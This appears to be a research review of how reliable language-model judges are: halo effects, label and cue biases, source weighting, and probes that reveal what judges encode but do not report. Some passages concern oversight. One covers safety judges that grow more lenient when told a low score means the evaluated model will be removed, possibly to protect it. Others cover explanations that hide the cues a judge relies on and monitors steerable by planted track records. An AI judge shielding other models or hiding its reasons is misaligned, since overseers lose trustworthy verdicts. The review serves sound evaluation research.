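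The same feature of the method can hide halo in the judges. If all of them give long essays higher scores on every competency, the model attributes this shared preference to the essays' quality, so it never appears in the residuals. The average of 0.264 may therefore be too low.

Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved and acknowledges running the second test only after seeing the result of the first. In a small follow-up on 125 essays, which was not part of the registered plan, six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease. The usual procedure had limited each reply to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason about the competencies before scoring them.

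### How many dimensions the scores have

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) measures how many dimensions judges' scores have. It arranges each judge's scores in a table with a row for every answer and a column for every criterion, then divides the variance among uncorrelated directions, ordered from most variance to least. A direction is a weighted combination of the criteria, such as their average. The effective rank is the fewest directions that together account for at least 95% of the variance.

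For four criteria with equal variance and the same correlation between every pair, the calculation gives:

| Correlation between criteria | Variance in the largest direction | Effective rank | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 78% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | 89% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.96 | 97% | 1 | 1.1 |

The last column applies Lopes's formula for the effective number of cues to the variances of the directions. Mukherjee and colleagues use that formula only for disagreement among human raters. In the table, a judge can have the maximum effective rank even when one direction contains 78% of the variance, so a high rank doesn't rule out a dominant impression.

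A low effective rank doesn't prove that a judge's score on one criterion influences its score on another. Suppose a judge scores answers on four uncorrelated criteria. Three have a variance of 1, and the fourth has a variance of 0.1 because the judge gives nearly every answer the same score on it. The first three account for 97% of the total variance, so the effective rank is 3 even though no criterion influences another.

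In one of the two benchmarks, 14 language models scored 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The scores from 11 of the models had an effective rank of 3 or less, compared with 4 for the human scores. But the human scores came from 15 people, and differences between them may add dimensions that no single person uses. The median model's scores also had less than half the spread of the human scores, so some of the low ranks may be due to a criterion on which the model's scores varied little.

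Judges that used more dimensions did not align much better with human scores. Across 40 judges, including fine-tuned versions, the correlation between effective rank and alignment was only 0.12. Extra dimensions help only if people use them too. A judge whose scores vary with grammar and formatting uses two dimensions but may agree less with patients than a judge that considers only whether they can afford the treatment. In the examples that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, judges scored medical completeness, while people gave weight to affordability and emotional reassurance.

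This is weak evidence against a link, because all 40 judges agreed poorly with people on this benchmark. Mukherjee and colleagues express agreement as an angle, where 90° means no correlation, and the judges' angles were between 85.0° and 89.9°. Each angle had a 95% interval 6.3° wide, while the standard deviation between judges was only 1.6°, so noise could hide a real relationship.

Their other benchmark gives clearer results. Five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlations between pairs of raters.

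| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

Of the three criteria, only task quality can be checked, by seeing whether the text meets the task's constraints. On the other two, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the judges agreed much less with people. The judges seem to score these two qualities by a common standard that differs from people's.

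Averaging the judges did not remove it. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well the average of five judges' scores correlated with the average of two people's scores, then did the same for the remaining person. For task quality, the correlation was about 0.63 for the judges and 0.55 for the person. For linguistic acceptability, it was only 0.38 for the judges and 0.43 for the person. Fine-tuning on the health benchmark was similarly limited. It raised the spread of the judges' scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but hardly changed the angle.

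### Broad criteria and checklists

It is most plausible that a single impression drives a judge's scores when the judge rates broad, overlapping criteria together in one reply, as in Arena-Hard Auto. Even there, we don't know how strongly the qualities themselves correlate. For essays, the evidence suggests a moderate halo effect that varies between judges, and scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces it. But two judges scoring summaries distinguished four broad criteria about as sharply as experts did.

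Zhu's checklists provide a cleaner test, although Zhu designed them for another purpose. Each answer contained a random selection of the ten facts, so knowing that one was present revealed little about the others. The average correlation between facts was 0.098 in both the correct verdicts and those of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation would have been much higher if the judge had marked every fact based on its general impression of the answer. The judge therefore made ten largely separate judgments in a single reply.

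The judge's errors still tended slightly to occur together. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the errors had been independent, so a judge that wrongly accepted one missing fact was more likely to accept another in the same answer. Some of this clustering came from checklist items that were hard in every answer. The answers also repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so the task was closer to finding a sentence than to assessing an argument. No one has tested whether judges keep their verdicts this separate when each item requires interpretation.

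## Changing one cue at a time in what a judge reads

Experiments that change a single cue in a judge's prompt have found opposite faults. Some judges change their verdicts because of a label that is irrelevant to the text. Others can state a relevant fact correctly when asked, but make the same decision regardless of which verdict the fact supports.

### Labels swapped between two answers

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After the two texts, the prompt included a made-up label for each, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. Each judge then saw the same pair with the labels swapped. Other labels described the source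 (human, expert, language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap places. Marioriyad and colleagues actually report a net difference, which is how often the judge picks the first text under one labelling minus how often it does so under the other. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the raw rates behind one of these figures. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a net shift of 30 points.

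At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have flipped, and as many as 86 could have, because flips in opposite directions cancel. For example, 58 flips towards the newer label and 28 towards the older one would give the same two rates.

Dates also shifted other judges' verdicts on ELI5, by 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32 for Qwen3-235B and 37 for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 70B. The table shows the net shifts on LitBench, in percentage points.

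| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points mean that swapping the dates changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs. Most judges also favoured older authors over younger ones. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people, like language-model judges, trusted identical text more when its label named a human author.

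Gender had little net effect, between −6 and +4 points, and the effects of ethnicity were also small and inconsistent. With 100 pairs, shifts of this size are hard to tell from chance. If 20 verdicts flip at random, the net difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A judge with a net shift near zero has no consistent preference, but the label may still have changed some of its verdicts.

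### What the judges' reasons mention

Each judge also gave a short reason for its choice. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of these reasons that mention the label. On ELI5, four of the six judges never mentioned the dates, while Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. On LitBench, no judge mentioned the dates in more than 5% of its reasons. In *The Silent Judge*, which tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was zero for every label.

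Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that anyone who audited a judge by reading its explanations would miss most of its reliance on labels. That is true of the explanations in their study, but the prompt made it likely that the judge would leave the labels out. The judge's instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, and to give its choice before a brief explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that reason at length before they decide.

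Mentioning a cue isn't good evidence of relying on it either. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 reasons, although the net shift was only 3 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 25%, and its net shift was zero.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether a label changes a judge's explanation when the verdict stays the same. Five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) compared two paraphrases of the same summary. Some prompts had no labels, while others attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive program. The remaining prompts swapped these labels or replaced them with placebos, credible-looking badges that carried no information.

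Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict did not change. These figures are hard to interpret because, by their formula, an average distance of 0.75 means that the numerical representations of two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same pair. The figures may instead be another measure they define, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In a separate test that padded one of the summaries, the distances were only 0.08 to 0.28.

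Their results on verdicts are also ambiguous. All of the movement in the ordinary judges' verdicts was towards the summary the label was supposed to favour when the labels were correct, but almost none was when they were swapped. A judge that followed the labels should have moved in that direction both times, so something else may have caused the movement. The measure is also a share of the total movement, so it can be 100% when hardly any verdicts change.

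The remedy Tapwal and colleagues propose looks more promising. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts. It then scores the summaries from these notes alone and derives the verdict from the scores. When they showed judges swapped labels and then the correct ones, ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while judges that wrote notes first changed 5% to 22%. This may be partly because the notes led judges to call most pairs a tie. However, judges that only considered the same four criteria also called most pairs a tie when there were no labels, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures.

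### Judges from late 2026

All six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each of its twelve tests changes one cue, such as the order of the answers or a claim that most people prefer one of them.

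A judge may change its verdict just because it receives the same prompt a second time, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract such changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat

If a judge changes 15% of its verdicts when the cue changes and 9% when it judges the same input again, the excess is 6 points. Swapping the order of the answers gave an excess of at most 6 points in the 2026 judges, compared with at least 21 in both older ones. The effects of claims about majority opinion and of famous models' names were no longer large enough for Lukassen and colleagues to call them biases.

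Other cues matter as much as before. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone or adding a citation still changes verdicts. Averaged over all the tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's excess is 11.3 points, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Some of these changes may be justified. The citations were invented, some of them implausibly, so a judge may have been right to mark an answer down for one. The 2026 judges also penalised padding, which does make a clear answer worse.

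Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In most tests, these models flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. This suggests that cues mostly change verdicts when the options are close. If ordinary judges behave similarly, the size of a verdict shift depends on how evenly matched the texts are as well as on the judge. That could explain why the average shift in *The Judge Who Never Admits* was about 23 points for creative writing but 18 for factual answers.

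Small average effects can also hide large ones. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents that Popov had written without AI help, on a scale from 0 to 10. The filename named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, "Sergey", "Chen" or nobody, and each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times. On average, naming an AI model lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, and raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12.

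Changing the filename shifted a single document's score by up to 0.39 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The direction of the effect also varied between documents. Gemini 4 Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for one document and 0.35 less for another, and these effects nearly cancelled in the average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude instead of a rival, and another 0.56 points lower. Similar cancellation could explain the small net effects of gender and ethnicity in the earlier judges.

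Popov repeated the test on 90 texts by language models. All three judges scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when it was labeled with an AI model's name than with a person's. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was the same for every text, compared with about 63% for the other two, so subtracting that judge's average bias would leave most of the label effect in place. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) adds that using a real model's name mixes a judge's preference for its own model family with the effect of that model's reputation.

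### Identifying a cue without using it

A judge can also fail to respond to something that should matter. For example, judges have sometimes graded nearly empty answers as correct. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) studied a subtler case in which a model must choose between conflicting reports.

They wrote 500 scenarios and tested 13 models. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00. Two later reports disagree about whether it is in the upper or the lower cabinet, and the model must choose the location that the evidence better supports at 14:00. The prompt also gives each source's track record. One source was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. Zhang and colleagues then exchange the two track records and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged:

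history-swap effect = P(choose B when B's source has the better record) − P(choose B when A's source has it)

An effect of 100 points means the model always sides with the source that has the better record, and an effect of zero means swapping the records doesn't change how often it chooses B. In a separate conversation, the model has to say which source was right more often. This shows whether it can identify the cue.

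Zhang and colleagues varied other cues in the same way. One report describes the situation at either 08:00 or 12:00, and comes either before or after the other report in the text. The reports come from either separate original records or a shared one. The table gives results for seven models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Except in the first column, the figures are differences in percentage points. A negative number for text order means the model favoured the report that came last in the text.

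| Model | Identifies the better source | History swap | Time of event | Text order | Separate records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 26.9 |
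| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

All seven models nearly always identify the better source, but they differ in how much they use that knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B identifies the better source 99.5% of the time but doesn't use that knowledge, while GPT-6 Sol uses it fully. Studies of models' internal activity have found similar gaps between what a model represents and what affects its output. Asking a judge about a fact therefore doesn't tell an operator whether the judge takes that fact into account.

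The identification scores overstate how well the weaker models understand the track records. When both sources had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B recognised this in 3% of cases or fewer, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 99%. Qwen3.8-27B also recalled both sources' exact numbers of correct reports only 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning turned off and the commercial models on their providers' settings, so some of the difference may come from whether the models could reason.

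These differences nearly disappear when the answer is certain. If the scenario includes a trusted record of the situation at 14:00, all seven models choose correctly at least 96% of the time. They would score almost equally on a benchmark made up of such questions.

### Changing the weights with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models use the evidence they had been ignoring. Before the final question, they added one of four texts. The first was irrelevant material of similar length, the second restated the relevant facts in prose, and the third listed those facts in a ledger. The fourth combined the ledger with an instruction to consider track records, quality, independence and timing when weighing evidence, and not to base the answer on the order of the text.

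| Added text | History swap, Qwen3.5-27B | History swap, Qwen3.6-27B | Size of order effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Size of order effect, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Repeating facts already in the prompt gave the track records some influence, and the rule gave them far more. The rule names track records explicitly, so the models may simply be following an instruction, but that would be good enough for an operator. The method failed with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its history-swap effect stayed below 1 point throughout, and every added text made the model more sensitive to order.

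The irrelevant material contained no evidence, yet it reduced the order effect by more than half in both larger models. So if verdicts change after an experiment adds a sentence to a prompt, that doesn't show that the sentence's meaning caused the change. For this reason, some audits of guard models compare each edit with a placebo edit.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, added such a sentence without a placebo. They had three open-weight judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The prompt was either neutral or included one of three messages about the models being evaluated: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

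They report that the share of unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the message. Their detailed results for the same two safety benchmarks give smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, message, benchmark and type of response, the share fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The judges seem to have become slightly more lenient, mostly on subtly harmful responses, which are the most borderline.

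The largest drop on these benchmarks was DeepSeek-R1-32B's, from 33.1% to 23.3% on subtly harmful responses. It came from the message about release to millions of users, although Gupta and colleagues' abstract links it to threats of retraining or removal. The threat of permanent removal lowered the same figure by only 2.3 points. If the judge had been protecting another model, this threat should have had more effect than the reward of release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes makes judges avoid conflict. A similar effect from any added text would explain the results equally well, and only a test with a neutral message of the same length could rule this out.

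They also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the message, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the count of zero may mean that the search didn't work, since the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which ought to turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful text.

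### When a cue deserves weight

*The Judge Who Never Admits* gave each text both labels in turn, so the labels carried no information. Nothing in the judges' input showed this, and some of the labels would have been useful if true. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and a judge that can't check every claim might reasonably prefer the newer one.

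A judge that chooses between two stories by their dates is harder to defend. An author's education may predict how well the author writes, but the judge can read the writing directly. It should give a label weight only for the information it adds to the text, and only if there is reason to believe the label. A monitor should be especially sceptical of labels that the system under review could have written.

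By this standard, GPT-6 Sol's history-swap effect of 100 points isn't a fault. Suppose the track records reflect the true accuracy of the sources, 7/8 and 1/2, and both locations are equally likely beforehand. If the more accurate source reports A and the other reports B, the odds in favour of A are:

(7/8 × 1/2) : (1/8 × 1/2) = 7 : 1

A is therefore 87.5% likely. Eight cases are a small sample, and a more cautious estimate of the accuracies, 8/10 and 5/10, gives odds of 4 to 1 for A. Either way, a model that has to pick the better-supported location should choose the better source's location every time. Its near-total dependence on the time of the event is just as reasonable, because the trusted record describes the situation at 10:00 and a report about 08:00 is out of date.

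GPT-6 Sol depends on more than two cues. Separate records made almost no difference in the table, perhaps because the track records already determined nearly every choice. In another test, two speakers gave the same report, and basing it on two separate records instead of one shared record changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points. Having one source repeat its report changed them by 23 points in the opposite direction.

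An effect of zero is not necessarily a fault either, and Zhang and colleagues treat the choice as having no correct answer. A model that was more than 87.5% confident the binder hadn't moved since 10:00 would choose its 10:00 location whichever source had the better record. This does little to justify the behaviour of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, whose choices changed when the prompt merely restated the facts. It also doesn't justify Qwen3.5-27B's 44-point preference for whichever report came last. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Qwen3.8-27B with the added texts.

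The experiment can't show how heavily GPT-6 Sol weights a track record, because the model would make the same choices whether it gave the better source a 51% or a 99% chance of being right. All the unequal track records were 7 of 8 against 4 of 8, so it is also unclear whether GPT-6 Sol would favor a source that had been right in 5 of 8 cases just as strongly. Tests with smaller gaps, or with stated probabilities instead of forced choices, would distinguish a model that weighs track records from one that always follows the source with the better record. The difference matters in a monitor, because anyone who could plant a slightly better track record in the input of a monitor that always follows the better record would control its verdict.

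## What a judge represents and what reaches its verdict

Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record, yet swapping the records didn't change its choices. When a judge ignores a cue, its verdicts alone can't show whether it never encoded the cue or encoded it but didn't use it. If the information is missing from the judge's internal states, the operator probably needs a better model. If it is there but doesn't affect the verdict, a different prompt or a little fine-tuning may be enough to make the judge use it.

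### How to tell encoding from use

A language model processes a prompt in several dozen layers, each of which computes activations for every token. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one position draw on those at earlier positions, but not later ones. The answer comes from the last position. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question and "Answer:", information about the text can reach the verdict only through the positions after the text.

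Researchers use three methods to examine this process:

- A probe, the same kind of small classifier that some developers use as a safety monitor, learns to predict a property of the text from the activations. If it works on new texts, the activations contain the information.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations, usually the difference between the average activations of two classes, and measures how the verdict changes.
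- Activation patching replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another run, such as a run on a different text or by a different version of the model. If the verdict moves towards that of the other run, the replaced activations carry the difference.

Suppose a judge's activations consist of two numbers: a, which is +1 for AI-written texts and −1 for human-written ones, and f, which measures formality. Its score for "AI" is u × a + f. The table compares three values of the weight u.

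| Weight u | Probe for authorship | Effect of raising a by 1 | Ranking of equally formal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | Score rises by 1 | Correct |
| 0 | Perfect | None | No better than chance |
| −1 | Perfect | Score falls by 1 | Reversed |

The probe gives the same result for all three judges because it doesn't use their verdicts, but steering distinguishes them. If a were missing from the activations, the probe would fail too.

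### Human or AI-written texts

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) splits the judge's side of the lens model into two steps. Encoding turns the cues in a text into internal activations, and readout turns the activations into an answer. Laubrock asked six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Each model came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which its developers had turned into an assistant. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries.

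Laubrock measured performance with sensitivity, or d′, from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. AUROCs of 0.5, 0.76 and 0.24 give d′ values of 0, 1 and −1 respectively. For the models' answers, the AUROC comes from the difference in log-probability between the words for "AI" and "human". A general tendency to answer "human" shifts this difference equally for every text, so it doesn't change d′ and can't make it negative. This matters because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

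| Texts | Classifier using word frequencies | Probes (median) | Base models' answers (average) | Post-trained models' answers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | Near the maximum | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | Near the maximum | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes and the word counts separate the classes well, but the judges' answers don't. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop that size would take a judge that starts at chance from an AUROC of 0.50 to about 0.41. d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, but it fell with all three prompt wordings Laubrock tried in only 8.

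A lens-model analysis of the chat messages suggests what went wrong. Laubrock measured 34 text properties and calculated the matching index G, which was between −0.49 and −0.61 for most post-trained models, so they tended to weight the cues in the wrong direction. They treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although these were more typical of the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models follow an outdated stereotype of AI text as formal and elaborate, but couldn't test this.

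When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, the probes also ranked the messages the wrong way round. A judge with one fixed rule could therefore do well on one kind of text and worse than chance on another, so a negative d′ doesn't have to mean that a model encodes authorship and then reverses it in its verdict.

Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to a stated share of AI-written texts. Laubrock told them in one prompt that 20% of the texts were AI-written and in another that 80% were. An ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" would rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8), or 2.77, from the first prompt to the second. The base models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The post-trained models' rise was larger partly because they give more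 extreme log-odds in general.

### Where the change occurs

Laubrock used patching to find where post-training had changed the authorship judgments. The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The developers of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, had released the version that came out of this stage. Laubrock ran the base and fine-tuned versions on the same prompt and exchanged their activations at chosen positions. The table gives d′ for Apertus on the textbook summaries, after an exchange at layer 16 of 32.

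| Positions exchanged | Base model with fine-tuned activations | Fine-tuned model with base activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| The text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Everything after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the activations at the tokens of the text itself made almost no difference, but swapping those at the question and the answer cue transferred the whole effect of fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2 at this layer.

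This shows where the difference is at layer 16, not where the model computes it, because by then the later positions have already gathered information from the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text positions also carried between 22% and 46% of the difference when Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned activations into the base model. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it at any layer. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changed the readout, but in Apertus it seems to have changed some of the encoding too.

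### Negated statements

Because the German texts are confidential or copyrighted, Laubrock repeated the analysis on 748 public pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, giving a d′ of 4.54, the maximum for this many pairs. Four base models separated them much less accurately in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

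| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because these models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

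A second probe suggests why two of the base models did so badly. Laubrock trained it on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". The models would make the same mistake if their answers relied on the same signal, but Laubrock didn't check whether this held for individual statements.

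In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mostly improved the encoding rather than the readout. Inserting the fine-tuned activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's own upper layers could read the new activations correctly. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the statement's activations transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model.

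To find out why post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship, Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data for fixed phrases. The search found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Such a search can miss examples, and many other parts of the data could have taught the model to read negations, so Laubrock then tested the effect of training data directly.

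### Two thousand labeled examples

Adding 16 labeled examples to the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages, but the post-trained model remained worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

For the training study, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. The training data for some versions also included 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts, with either correct or random labels.

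| Test texts | No authorship examples | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on the correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text and made them worse than chance on the fourth. The model's encoding of the texts hardly changed. Probes trained on the base model's activations worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model's, and a probe could still separate the chat messages with a d′ of 1.32.

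Laubrock also tested which signal the new readout used. A probe for authorship, trained on news in the original base model, scored each chat message. These scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word and character counts in the same news texts correlated at only 0.32 and 0.43 with the first group's answers. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned to use a signal that the base model already encoded for news, and they also used it on chat messages, where it points to the wrong answer.

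Anyone who fine-tunes a judge on labels from one kind of text faces the same risk, and tests on similar texts won't reveal it. The study doesn't explain the original decline of 0.34 in OLMo 2's official version, though, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### Summary quality

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied a more typical task for a judge than assessing authorship. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Experts had rated the same summaries.

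Haldar and colleagues recorded each judge's activations just before it gave its score and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They called a feature selective if it was active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated high, or on those rated low. Each criterion had between 42 and 87 selective features. The researchers trained probes on these features to predict the expert ratings and tested them on 320 other summaries.

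The table gives Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement with the experts that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, reported score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

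The probes did better in seven of the eight comparisons, although the differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. A few dozen features were about as informative as all the numbers in a model's activations (5,376 for Gemma 3 and 5,120 for Qwen 3.5).

The negative agreement on fluency may reflect stricter scoring by the judges rather than reversed answers like those on authorship. Unlike d′, α falls when one rater is stricter than the other. If the experts gave every summary a 5 and the judge gave every summary a 3, α would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any summary above another. The experts did rate most summaries highly for fluency. The judges may have marked nearly all of them down, because their rubric asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. The crowd workers who rated the same summaries had an α of −0.39 with the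 experts.

A probe learns the experts' scale from its training labels, which gives it an advantage over a judge without those labels. To account for this, Haldar and colleagues also fitted the reported scores to the expert ratings. Agreement improved but remained below that of the probes, so the difference in scale explains only part of the gap.

They also asked whether a judge uses the same features for every criterion. They selected features separately on two halves of the training summaries, then calculated what share of the smaller set also appeared in the other set. The overlap averaged 0.86 in Gemma 3 and 0.83 in Qwen 3.5 for the same criterion, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for different criteria.

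Haldar and colleagues conclude that the judges distinguish between the criteria. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 3.5, because most of Gemma 3's features are common to several criteria. The selection of features also depends on the expert ratings, which differ between criteria. Even a judge that forms a single general impression of a summary encodes many other things about it, so selecting with different ratings would yield different features.

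### Information that a judge never uses

The main objection to all such studies is that a probe can find information the model never uses. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that a judge uses these features when scoring.

Laubrock's results show that a successful probe may mean little. A probe on the average input embedding of a chat message, which is the list of numbers that represents its words before any layer has processed them, had a d′ of 1.48, slightly higher than the median for probes deep in the network. Such a probe mainly detects differences in word choice between people and AI models, which a word count also shows, so its success doesn't justify saying that the model "knows" who wrote the message.

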